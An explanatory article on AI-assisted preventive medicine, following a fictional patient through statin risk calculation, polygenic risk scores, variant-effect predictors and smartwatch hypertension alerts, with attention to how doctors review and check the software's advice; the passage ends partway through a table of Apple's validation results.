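# AI advice in preventive medicine with doctors making the final decision

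## How software and doctors divide a preventive decision

Preventive medicine aims to stop a disease before it starts, or to catch it before it does harm. For decades, doctors have used calculators that estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years from their age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Newer software also uses genomes, smartwatch recordings and electrocardiograms. Besides estimating risk, much of it suggests a next step, such as a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug), an earlier scan or a blood pressure check.

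Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. A clinician is any licensed professional who decides on care, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists. A co-pilot is CDS that suggests a clinical action and leaves the decision to a clinician. In preventive care, that clinician is usually a doctor, who holds final clinical authority, meaning the power and duty to accept, change or reject the suggestion before it affects the patient. A product description cannot establish whether doctors exercise that authority in practice.

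### From a blood test to a pill

Peter, a fictional patient, is 48, feels well, has no known heart disease and takes no medication. His LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, is 140 mg/dL (3.6 mmol/L), and his blood pressure is a little high. His ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 4%. Deciding whether to prescribe him a statin, and carrying out that decision, takes seven steps: measurement, risk estimate, suggestion, review, conversation, treatment and follow-up.

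People do the measuring. A nurse takes Peter's blood pressure, a laboratory measures his cholesterol and kidney function, and he reports whether he smokes. Errors in these inputs affect every later step. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the American Heart Association's 2023 risk formulas in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*. They found that raising systolic blood pressure from 90 to 200 mmHg increases the calculated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from 2.3% to 11.9% for a 50-year-old man with otherwise average values. An inaccurate reading could therefore move someone like Peter across a treatment threshold.

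Software then computes the risk without human involvement. Besides blood pressure, the PREVENT equations use age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and any current treatment for blood pressure or cholesterol. Krishnan and colleagues calculated that an average man reaches a 3% risk at about 50. Peter's risk is 4% even without heart failure, which the 3% figure includes, so he is clearly above average for his age.

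A large failure occurred at this step in Britain. In April 2016 TPP, which supplies the SystmOne record system to general practitioners (GPs), found that its built-in copy of the QRISK2 heart-risk calculator was misreading codes in patients' records. According to a notice published in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, scores since 2009 may have been wrong wherever the software had filled in the calculator from the record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the values themselves got correct scores. The MHRA, the UK regulator, confirmed that some scores were too high and others too low, but judged the overall risk to the affected patients low. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients at 2,600 practices were affected, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. Their doctors were free to disregard any of those scores but had little reason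 to, because nothing about a wrong score's appearance distinguished it from a correct one.

The software needs a rule to turn the number into a suggestion. US doctors now work from the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026), and Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises its thresholds. At a ten-year risk of 5% or more, the doctor should start cholesterol-lowering treatment. From 3% to just under 5%, the borderline range, a statin is reasonable after the clinician and patient have discussed it. Peter's risk is 4%, so a co-pilot that follows the guideline would display "discuss a statin" rather than "start a statin".

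Programmers can also code the rule incorrectly. *SMARTHealth India* (2014) describes the first test of a mobile tool for assessing heart risk in rural India, in which only 29 of 42 calculated variables matched an independent calculation, mainly because an engineer had misread rules written in plain language. After corrections, all the variables matched. When doctors reviewed 100 cases, they agreed with every risk figure but disputed four of the treatment recommendations, chiefly because opinions differed on how to treat certain patients, which debugging cannot resolve.

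The rule also determines which patients the software does not flag. *Effect of Clinical Decision Support at Community Health Centers* (2022) reports a trial of CV Wizard, a tool that alerted the staff who show patients to their rooms. With two clicks, they could open and print advice for the clinician and patient. Apart from people with diabetes or existing cardiovascular disease, the tool flagged only patients who could cut their ten-year risk by more than 10 percentage points by meeting guideline targets. Peter's entire risk is 4%, so the tool would not flag him.

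Peter's doctor comes in only at the review. Khan and Eaton describe the work as "calculate, personalize, reclassify". After the software calculates the risk, the doctor looks for what the equations leave out, such as early heart disease in the family, a chronic inflammatory illness or a high level of lipoprotein(a), an inherited cholesterol particle. These findings, called risk enhancers, favour treatment when the standard estimate leaves the choice open. If the choice is still unclear, a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries can move the patient into a higher or lower risk category. The doctor can fail by either approving or dismissing the software's suggestion without reading it.

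Then the doctor and Peter talk. The doctor could tell him that a statin would lower his risk by a quarter, or that it would lower his risk from 4% to 3%. Both are true, but the first makes the benefit sound much larger. Khan and Eaton advise clinicians to explain risk in absolute terms, which here means telling Peter that his risk would fall from 4% to 3%.

Treatment is largely up to Peter, who has to take a pill every day for years. As *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) points out, a projected risk reduction assumes that the patient takes every dose, and the clinician needs to know that the software's projection depends on this. At follow-up the clinic repeats the cholesterol test, which someone has to order and act on. For a borderline patient, the goal is a fall in LDL of 30% to 49%, to below 100 mg/dL. A good result shows that the drug is lowering Peter's cholesterol, but not that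 it has prevented anything.

### Reading the numbers

Six terms recur in evaluations of such systems. The examples for sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all use the same invented test, given to 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | The chance that a person develops a disease within a stated period | Of 100 people like Peter, 4 have a heart attack or stroke within ten years: 4% |
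| Relative risk | One group's risk divided by another's | 3% with a statin against 4% without: 0.75, or "25% lower" |
| Sensitivity | The share of people with the condition whom the test flags | The test flags 90 of the 100 who have it: 90% |
| Specificity | The share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag | The test leaves 9,405 of the other 9,900 unflagged: 95% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged people who have the condition | The test flags 585 people, of whom 90 have it: 15% |
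| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which disease occurs | Of 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 4%, about 40 have an event; if 80 do, the prediction is too low |

The 15% positive predictive value surprises most people. The test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but the condition is so rare that about 85% of the people it flags are healthy. If one person in ten had the condition, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 67%. Prevention mostly deals with healthy people, so the lower figure is more typical.

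The estimated drop in Peter's risk from 4% to 3% is based on pooled trials. Among people without previous cardiovascular disease, each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL cut major cardiovascular events by 25%, according to *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* (2026). A 30% fall from Peter's starting LDL is about 1.1 mmol/L. But the same data show a 39% cut among people with the lowest event rates, a group that includes Peter, while *A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation* (2026) puts the effect at 20% to 22% at every level of risk. His gain could therefore be from about 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, and one point is a fair working figure.

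The doctor has to weigh that benefit against the harms. These are roughly the same whatever the patient's starting risk, so they matter most when the benefit is smallest. The best-documented harm is diabetes. *A fibrosis-informed refinement* cites one extra case for every 255 patients who take a statin for four years. If that rate held for ten years, there would be about one extra case per 100 patients, compared with the one heart attack or stroke avoided. The two are not equally serious, and Peter's own risk of diabetes may be well below that of the trial participants. Still, a reasonable person could decide for or against a statin, which is why the guideline calls for a discussion.

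### Why prevention is a special case

Medical software makes two kinds of estimate that are easy to confuse. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a person has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability that something will happen later. A smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat is making a diagnostic estimate, which a doctor can check with an electrocardiogram the same week. Peter's 4% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years is a prognostic estimate. No test can confirm it, and whether or not he has one, the outcome will be compatible with 4%.

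A doctor can't learn which patients a preventive drug has helped. Suppose 100 people like Peter take a statin for ten years. Three have an event anyway, one avoids an event because of the drug, and 96 would have been fine without it. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* (Vineis, 2025) cites the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's term for this, the prevention paradox, in which a measure that does a population much good "offers little to each participating individual". A patient with chest pain can benefit from treatment today, but Peter feels fine and will most likely never notice any effect.

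Doctors get patchy feedback even on their diagnoses. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (2023) describes them as finding out by chance how they did, from a malpractice subpoena or from running into a colleague, although expertise in any field depends on accurate and timely feedback. In prevention, better records would not fix this for a single case. If Peter stays healthy on the statin, or has a heart attack after a decision to wait, his doctor learns almost nothing about whether the decision was right.

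A health system could check a 4% prediction by following thousands of patients who received it and counting the events. But if their doctors respond to the 4% by prescribing statins, perhaps only 3% will have an event, and an accurate model will look badly calibrated. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) discusses this "prediction paradox", in which predictions change treatment and so invalidate themselves. It also shows how the same problem can distort a model from the start. The developers of QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, excluded people already on statins but ignored statins that people started later. The score therefore estimates the risk for someone who may well start treatment later. A doctor who takes it as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk and may treat too few people.

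### Three meanings of final authority

Saying that the doctor has final authority can mean that she has the legal power to decide, that she is able to judge the software's advice, or that she routinely judges it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A doctor's legal power to make the final decision comes from licensing law and hospital rules, and the duties attached to it differ between countries. That power matters little if the doctor's refusal has no effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The first is causal power, which means the overseer must be able to make a relevant difference. The paper contrasts this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A clinical equivalent would be a reject button that does not cancel a scan the software has already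 booked.

Practical ability corresponds to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what to do about it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) turns this into a list for developers. Clinicians should be able to see which inputs the software needs, how the algorithm was built and tested, whether the test population resembles their own patients, and which of this patient's values are missing. They also need time to review this information. A doctor who has four minutes and sees only "4%, consider statin" on the screen can legally refuse the advice but has no good grounds for refusing or accepting it.

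The remaining conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, are closest to habit, though the match is loose. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Approving a long run of mostly sensible suggestions for mostly healthy people is fairly similar. The QRISK2 fault falls between ability and habit. Any GP could have exposed it by entering a few patients' values by hand and comparing the scores, but nobody found it for about seven years.

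A signature at the end of the process therefore proves little more than the doctor's legal power to decide. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 reports and found that the clinical systems in contact with patients left decisions to professionals. They caution that a professional's presence at the end of a workflow does not show that the review was informed, timely or independent. None of the 28 reports evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error. A buyer of a co-pilot can check legal power in the hospital's policies and ability by testing doctors on a few faulty cases, but can check habit only by observing doctors over months of ordinary work.

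### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. Sterz and colleagues quote psychologists' original description of it as using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". The FDA guidance divides the resulting errors into commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, and omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. It would be an error of commission if Peter's doctor prescribed a high-dose statin because a coding fault had turned his 4% into 8%. If the doctor never asked about Peter's father's heart attack at 50 because CV Wizard didn't prompt the question, the error would be one of omission. That error would be harder to find afterwards because there would be no accepted or rejected suggestion to look up.

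Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A doctor might reject a sound suggestion because the previous ten alerts that morning were useless. The two errors have to be counted separately, because a doctor can avoid under-reliance by approving everything or over-reliance by dismissing everything. A low count of one error is therefore weak evidence that the doctor is using the advice well.

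Automation bias gets worse in urgent situations, according to the FDA, because users lack the time to weigh other information. Prevention has an advantage here, since the decision about Peter's statin can wait a week. But wrong advice is harder to identify in prevention, because nobody can tell from Peter's later health whether the advice was wrong. The error has to be something a person can check on the day, such as a false input, a misapplied threshold or a drug he should not take. Researchers who study whether doctors follow wrong advice plant errors of this kind.

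## Estimating disease risk from a genome

Software can estimate disease risk from DNA in two ways. It can look for a monogenic variant, a change in a single gene that by itself raises disease risk substantially, or calculate a polygenic risk score, a weighted sum of many common variants that each have a small effect. The standard monogenic example in heart disease is familial hypercholesterolaemia, which causes very high LDL cholesterol from birth. *Polygenic Risk Scores in Cardiovascular Prevention* (Banjer, 2026) traces it to variants in the genes LDLR, APOB and PCSK9.

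According to *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025), carriers of a genetic variant that causes familial hypercholesterolaemia have about 15 times the usual risk of coronary artery disease up to the age of 50. People in the top 5% of a recent polygenic score have about three times the risk of everyone else. They are a much larger group, though, since only about one person in 300 has familial hypercholesterolaemia.

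### How a laboratory judges a single variant

Everyone's genome differs from the reference sequence in millions of places, and nearly all the differences are harmless. Among the hardest to judge are missense variants, in which one changed DNA letter replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. The change may stop the protein from working or have no effect. Laboratories sort variants into five classes, from benign through "uncertain significance" to pathogenic (disease-causing), under guidelines that two US professional bodies published in 2015. To classify a variant, laboratories weigh how rare it is, whether it is inherited along with the disease in a family, what it does to the protein in experiments, what symptoms the patient has, and what computer models predict.

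Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds that the variant causes disease. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* gives the usual starting probability as 10% and the usual likelihood ratio for the strongest category of evidence as 350. Many laboratories use a points scale on which that category earns eight points, so each point roughly doubles the odds. Six points raise the probability from 10% to 90%, enough to classify the variant as "likely pathogenic", and ten raise it above 99%, enough for "pathogenic".

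AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model, provides one of these pieces of evidence. It scores missense variants from 0 to 1, using the protein's structure, how well evolution has conserved the affected part of the protein, and how often humans and other primates carry the change. ClinGen, a US-funded programme that sets standards for interpreting variants, has calibrated the scores. The table lists the resulting cut-offs, taken from *Integrated in silico assessment of the regulatory and structural consequences*, and adds the probability each implies.

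| AlphaMissense score | Points | Probability that the variant is pathogenic, with no other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990 or more | +4 | 68% |
| 0.972 to 0.989 | +3 | 50% |
| 0.906 to 0.971 | +2 | 32% |
| 0.792 to 0.905 | +1 | 19% |
| 0.170 to 0.791 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.100 to 0.169 | −1 | 5% |
| 0.071 to 0.099 | −2 | 2.5% |
| 0.070 or less | −3 | 1% |

Even the highest score leaves about one chance in three that the variant is harmless. *A comprehensive framework for the interpretation of TTN missense variants* notes that ClinGen's cut-offs are also stricter than the developers' own. The developers suggested 0.564 as the threshold for "likely pathogenic", so a variant that scores 0.7 would get that label but no points under ClinGen's cut-offs. A co-pilot that displays the model's own label can therefore badly overstate the evidence.

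AlphaMissense does fairly well in small clinical comparisons. An expert panel on an inherited lung disease reported in *Adaptation of ACMG/AMP Guidelines for Clinical Classification of BMPR2 Variants* that AlphaMissense agreed with its classification of 12 of 15 variants, while three other tools each agreed on five. *AlphaMissense prediction for the evaluation of missense variants in the diagnostic setting* tested the model on 45 variants from patients with neuromuscular disease, all already classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The model classified 31 as pathogenic, 10 as ambiguous and 4 as benign.

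Running more tools doesn't solve this. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* warns that REVEL, another popular predictor, uses biological features that other tools also use, so a laboratory that counts REVEL and another tool separately may be counting the same evidence twice. Experiments on the protein provide more independent evidence. But according to *Structural distance to the tRNA-synthetase binding interface predicts pathogenicity*, the methods that test thousands of variants at once have covered only a small fraction of genes and can miss harmful variants if the laboratory conditions are wrong.

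A damaged protein also doesn't always cause illness. Suppose a genome test found a missense variant in Peter's LDLR gene with a score of 0.98, which the table translates to a 50% chance of being pathogenic. Adults with familial hypercholesterolaemia usually have an LDL above 190 mg/dL, but Peter's is 140 without treatment, so his blood test is good evidence against the diagnosis. *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies* reports that carriers of mutations linked to severe pain disorders showed no sign of unusual pain among volunteers in UK Biobank, a health study of 500,000 people. Researchers first find most such mutations in patients and their families, which makes the mutations look more dangerous than they are in the general population.

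Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics* that scores from earlier models cannot be compared across genes. Their model, popEVE, combines evolutionary data with human population data to put variants in all genes on one scale. According to Harvard Medical School, it can separate variants that lead to death in childhood from those that lead to death in adulthood. AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, covers the roughly 98% of the genome that does not code for protein. It takes in a million DNA letters and predicts how a change affects gene activity (*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, 2026). Béchard notes in Scientific American that it is not designed to predict traits from a complete personal genome.

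Clinicians mostly use these predictions to diagnose people who are already ill. The Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* reports that popEVE has helped a clinician-researcher in Barcelona make several rare-disease diagnoses, and that its developers are working with Genomics England and two US children's hospitals. BIST's *AI learns from the tree of life to support rare disease diagnosis* stresses that doctors still need the patient's history and symptoms. A healthy person has no symptoms, so the same prediction is weaker evidence in prevention.

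### Adding up a polygenic score

A polygenic score requires no verdict on any single variant. For each one, the software counts how many copies of the risk version a person carries (none, one or two), multiplies the count by a weight and adds up the results:

score = β₁n₁ + β₂n₂ + … + βₘnₘ

Here n is the number of copies of a variant, β is its effect size and m is the number of variants, which ranges from a few hundred to a few million.

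The weights come from genome-wide association studies, which compare how often people with and without a disease carry each variant. If each copy of a variant multiplies the odds of disease by 1.10, its weight is the natural logarithm of 1.10, or 0.095. A variant that multiplies the odds by 1.05 per copy has a weight of 0.049. For someone with one copy of the first and two of the second, the weights add up to 0.095 + 0.098 = 0.193, which corresponds to 21% higher odds than having neither variant.

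People inherit neighbouring variants together, so one harmful variant makes its neighbours look harmful too. Developers usually thin out correlated variants so that the score doesn't count one signal several times, as *When Genetics Meets the Mediterranean Diet Across Metabolic Diseases* describes. They also have to decide how much evidence a variant needs. Association studies normally require a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, because they test millions of variants at once. But *Pharmacogenomics of Atherosclerotic Plaque* notes that adding variants that miss this threshold can improve a score's predictions, even though some of them will be noise.

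A raw score of 0.193 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other people's scores. The software subtracts the average score in a reference population and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The result, called z, converts to a percentile. A z of 0 is the 50th percentile, and a z of 1.65 is the 95th.

### From the 95th percentile to a 7% risk

Suppose Peter's polygenic score for heart disease is at the 95th percentile, about 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, and that each standard deviation multiplies the hazard by 1.5. The hazard is the rate at which people who are still free of the disease develop it. Peter's hazard is then 1.5 to the power of 1.65, or about 1.95, times that of someone with the mean score.

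Peter's 4% is an average for people with his age, blood pressure and cholesterol, whatever their genes. High scores raise the hazard by more than low scores reduce it, so the average hazard in such a group is about 1.09 times the hazard at the mean score. The multiplier for his 4% is therefore 1.95 ÷ 1.09, or about 1.8, rather than 1.95.

Ratman, Tshiaba and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic risk scores improve CAD risk prediction*, combine a multiplier of this kind with a clinical risk as follows:

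new risk = 1 − (1 − clinical risk)^multiplier

For Peter, this is 1 − 0.96^1.8, or about 7%. Software that wrongly used 1.95 would give 7.6%. At the 5th percentile, his risk would be 1.9%.

All this assumes that the score is independent of the clinical factors, but some of the variants in a heart disease score act by raising LDL or blood pressure, which Peter's clinic has already measured. Some scores include such variants on purpose. A widely cited 2023 score includes genetic signals for blood pressure and body mass index, according to *From polygenic risk to digital twins* (Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues, 2026). Ratman and colleagues estimated their score's effect after adjusting for age and sex, but not for cholesterol or blood pressure. They then corrected the average prediction at each level of clinical risk, but the formula can still count an individual's inherited high cholesterol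 twice.

One test of the assumption is whether people with similar clinical risk but different genetic scores develop disease at different rates. Ratman and colleagues studied people with a clinical risk of 5% to just under 20%. Among White participants, 27.5% of those in the top fifth of genetic scores developed coronary disease within ten years, compared with 8.9% in the bottom fifth. The average scores in those two groups are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the result corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 1.55 per standard deviation, which makes the assumed 1.5 reasonable for coronary disease.

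But Peter's 4% includes strokes, which a coronary score predicts less well. *Adding a polygenic risk score to the PREVENT clinical risk tool*, a conference abstract, reports a test with the equations Peter's doctor uses, in nearly 60,000 members of a US health system. Among people with a PREVENT risk of 5% to 7.5%, 8.8% of the top fifth had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal coronary event within ten years, against 4.8% of the bottom fifth. Risk therefore rises by a factor of only about 1.25 per standard deviation of the score, which would take Peter from 4% to 5.6%. This is probably the better estimate for him, since the study's equations, outcomes and level of risk are close to his. Genomics (2025), the company that ran the study, correctly describes the same result as a near-doubling of the odds, but this compares the top fifth with the bottom fifth, and a patient wants to know how he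 compares with the average.

The effect may also vary with the patient's other risks. In *Enhanced Risk Prediction for Coronary Heart Disease by Leveraging Polygenic Risk Score*, a score significantly improved predictions for people with high blood pressure but not for those without it. If this difference is real, a single multiplier for everyone would miss it.

The usefulness of a genetic score depends on whom the clinic tests. Researchers often measure a model by its C-index, the chance that it ranks someone who develops the disease above someone who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. *Polygenic risk scores for cardiovascular disease*, a review, finds that genetic scores typically add only 0.01 to 0.03 to the C-index of clinical models. Younger adults seem to benefit more. Banjer cites a British study of people aged 40 to 54 in which the clinical model QRISK2 flagged 26% of those who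 later had a cardiovascular event, and 38% when combined with a genetic score.

Hingorani is sceptical of genetic risk scores. A score with an effect of about 1.5 per standard deviation detects only 11% of future cases if it flags 5% of people who won't get the disease. In his reanalysis of a pilot with 836 people at NHS health checks, adding a score left eligibility for statins unchanged in 90%, moved 5% above the threshold and moved 5% below it. This is a strong argument against screening whole populations, but a weaker one against testing people whose clinical risk doesn't settle whether to treat them. One modelling study that Antoun and colleagues cite estimated that testing all British adults aged 40 to 75 would prevent one extra cardiovascular event per 5,750 people tested, compared with one per 340 if only those with a ten-year risk of 5% to 10% were tested.

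### Why accuracy depends on ancestry

Most variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit together with a nearby variant that causes disease, and these pairings differ between populations. A marker that works well in Europeans, who dominate the source data, may be almost useless in people of African ancestry. How common each variant is also differs between populations, which shifts their average scores. Comparing each person with a reference group of similar ancestry corrects this shift but doesn't make weak markers more informative.

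Newer scores use data from several populations. Ratman and colleagues, most of whom work for companies that sell genetic tests, built separate scores for five ancestries. Their software estimates what fraction of a person's genome resembles each reference population and weights the five scores accordingly, so it need not assign someone of mixed ancestry to a single group. For coronary disease, the hazard ratio per standard deviation was 1.69 in Hispanic participants, 1.77 in East Asian participants and 1.82 in South Asian participants. These are within or close to the range for White participants, 1.47 to 1.82. The South Asian estimate is based on only 69 cases, and the true value could plausibly be as low as 1.43.

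In Black participants it was 1.35. Ratman and colleagues attribute this to smaller source studies and the greater genetic diversity of African populations. The table shows what such differences would mean for someone who, like Peter, starts with a clinical risk of 4%. The risk at the 50th percentile barely changes from row to row, so the useful comparison is between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

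| Hazard ratio per standard deviation | Source of the figure | Risk at 5th percentile | Risk at 50th percentile | Risk at 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Heart attack and stroke, PREVENT study | 2.7% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| 1.35 | Coronary disease, Black participants | 2.4% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| 1.5 | Illustration | 1.9% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| 1.82 | Coronary disease, South Asian participants | 1.3% | 3.4% | 8.7% |

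The less predictive a score is, the less a high or low result should change a patient's estimated risk. Software that applies the South Asian figure to a Black patient would overestimate risk when the score is high and underestimate it when the score is low. The score is still informative for Black patients. Among Black participants with a clinical risk of 5% to 20%, 14.6% of those in the top fifth of scores developed coronary disease, compared with 5.0% of those in the bottom fifth.

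### When two scores disagree about one person

Two polygenic risk scores can be equally accurate across a population and still rank the same person very differently. *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores* (Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 scores in more than 260,000 people from three US biobanks. Of these, 46 performed about equally well at the population level, according to Penn Medicine's *Study highlights inconsistencies of genetic markers for predicting heart disease* (2024). Yet 20% of participants were in the top 5% on at least one score and in the bottom 5% on at least one other.

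That 20% overstates the problem a doctor would face, because with 46 scores each person has many chances to land at an extreme. Correlations between pairs of scores are more informative. *Benchmarking Alzheimer's disease prediction* found correlations above 0.90 between some scores built from the same association study, and as low as 0.22 between scores built from different ones. The source data mattered more than the statistical method.

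Suppose two heart scores have a correlation of 0.6, around the middle of that range, and Peter is at the 95th percentile on the first. On the second, he is most likely at about the 84th percentile, but he could plausibly be anywhere from the 28th to the 99th. With a hazard ratio of 1.5, the second score could put his risk anywhere from 3% to 10%, but the doctor's screen shows a single figure of 7%.

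Combining scores gives more consistent results. *Precision Medicine in Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* cites a comparison of 57 coronary scores in which the people ranked in the top 10% varied widely from score to score, but much less once the researchers merged several scores into one. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, combined scores for a test that covers eight cardiovascular conditions. The American College of Cardiology's *Integrated Polygenic Risk Scores Offer Implementable Framework For Predicting CV Traits* (2026) describes the test's validation in 53,306 patients. However, merging scores can't correct a gap they all share, and Mass General Brigham acknowledges that many of its source scores come from people of mainly European ancestry.

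### What a doctor can check

Doctors can already order that test, and patients pay for it themselves, according to the Broad Institute's *Mass General Brigham launches genetic test to predict risk*. The test report rates a patient's genetic risk for each condition as high, average or low, and a graph compares the patient with the general population. For coronary disease, people in the top 10% of genetic risk had 3.7 times the odds of those at average risk. A doctor who multiplied Peter's 4% by 3.7 would get about 15%, which is far too high if the effects in the table above are right. To turn "high" into an absolute risk, she needs the patient's percentile, the hazard ratio per standard deviation and the outcome that ratio refers to.

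With those, she can redo the last step on a calculator. She can also look up a published score in the PGS Catalog, a public database that lists the ancestry of the people whose data were used to derive the weights, train the score and evaluate it. She can ask the laboratory how many of the score's variants it failed to read. Ratman and colleagues excluded from their validation anyone missing more than 5% of the variants. Where they could not infer a variant, they substituted the population average, which pulls a score towards the middle. She can also compare the result with Peter's family history, although a healthy family doesn't rule out a high score.

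She can't check the sum itself. Each of the million variants contributes too little for an error in it to stand out, and some companies keep their scores' weights secret. A GP who doubted a QRISK2 score could retype a few values and compare the results, but nobody can re-enter a million variants by hand. No blood test measures Peter's true polygenic risk either.

Buyers of the software can do more, because they can test it on many patients at once. They could run a second score on a few hundred existing samples and count how many people change category, or send the laboratory the same sample twice under different names. They could also ask the vendor for results in people whose outcome is already known. *Evaluating Individual Level Performance of Polygenic Risk Scores* reports on 1,184 patients who developed coronary disease before 55 despite low clinical risk and without diabetes or severely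 raised cholesterol. A genetic score is supposed to identify such patients, so a vendor should be able to say what share of them its score flags.

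## Detecting early disease from wearables and other sensors

A person's genome barely changes over a lifetime, so a genetic score can't show whether Peter's blood pressure has risen in the past year. A sensor on his wrist or chest might. If it flags possible hypertension (high blood pressure), a nurse can check with a cuff.

### From a flash of light to an alert

Cedars-Sinai's *Can a Smartwatch Really Detect Hypertension?* explains that a small LED on the back of a smartwatch shines light into the wrist and a sensor detects changes in blood volume. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the vessels under the skin. This blood absorbs light, so slightly less returns to the sensor. The rise and fall in returning light, plotted over time, forms a pulse wave. The technique is called photoplethysmography, or PPG.

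The pulse wave's shape depends partly on the state of the arteries. The wave rises steeply as the heart ejects blood, and part of it reflects back from further down the arteries. Stiff arteries carry the wave faster, so the reflection arrives sooner and changes the shape. Stiff arteries and high blood pressure often go together, but age, cold hands and a loose strap also alter the recorded wave. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) notes that PPG does not measure arterial pressure directly.

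The Apple Watch's hypertension notification is based on PPG recordings and doesn't estimate blood pressure. According to Apple's validation paper (2025), the watch records 60 seconds of PPG about every two hours while the wearer sits still. A deep-learning model converts each recording into a set of numbers that describe the wave, and simpler linear models turn those numbers into a hypertension score. The software discards recordings made during sleep, averages the remaining scores over 30 days and alerts the user if the average exceeds a threshold. Apple set the threshold to keep false alarms low, which means it misses more cases.

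### Learning from recordings without a diagnosis

Watches produce vast numbers of recordings, but few come with a blood pressure reading. Developers therefore train a model in two stages. They first teach it the general structure of the signal from unlabelled recordings, which is called pretraining, and then use a smaller labelled set to teach it a particular task. A model pretrained broadly enough to serve many tasks is called a foundation model. Apple trained its deep-learning model on unlabelled data from more than 86,000 people, and its linear models on data from about 9,800 people who also used a cuff at home, according to the FDA's clearance summary for the feature (2025).

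Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* (November 2026) describes a system that takes a similar approach. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *谷歌AI新研究* (2026) outlines the method. Google pretrained the model on more than 490,000 hours of recordings using contrastive learning, which teaches a model to give similar outputs for recordings that belong together, such as two from the same person, and different outputs for the rest. This training doesn't require diagnoses. The finished system averages its outputs for 15-second segments over several days, adds the wearer's height as a proxy for artery length, and computes a probability of hypertension.

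Some developers use data from one sensor to help train a model that reads another. *Smartwatch Photoplethysmography-Derived Heart Age via ECG-Guided Cross-Modal Pretraining as a Digital Biomarker* (2026) used the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical signal, to guide the pretraining of a model that reads PPG. OPPO watches recorded both signals at the same time.

The datasets used to train wearable models have grown quickly. In 2026, researchers pretrained a foundation model on over a trillion minutes of wearable data from five million people, an average of about 140 days each. They tested it on 35 tasks and reported gains over simpler baselines. The value of such gains to a clinic depends on the baseline. Age and body mass index (BMI) predict hypertension fairly well on their own, and a model could do well on a benchmark by using the pulse wave to infer the wearer's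 age, which a doctor already knows. A buyer should therefore ask how much the sensor improves on a model that uses only the medical record.

Benchmarks for cuffless blood pressure have other weaknesses. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation* attributes some impressive results to overlap between training and test data, and others to recalibrating the device against a cuff so often that it adds little information beyond the cuff readings. *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion* (2026) tested several algorithms on a Google Pixel Watch without calibration, but in only 40 people. The errors were larger in those with obesity.

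### How much an alert changes the probability

Apple's main validation study enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff, and 1,863 provided enough data for the analysis. The feature alerted more people in each higher blood pressure category.

| Average home reading (mmHg) | Participants | Alerted |
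|---|---|---|
| Normal: below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 (4.7%) |
| Elevated: 120 to 129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 (17.2%) |
| Stage 1 hypertension: 130 to 134, or 80 to 84 | 304 | 90 (29.6%) |
| Stage 2 hypertension: at least 135, or at least 85 | 281 | 151 (53.7%) |

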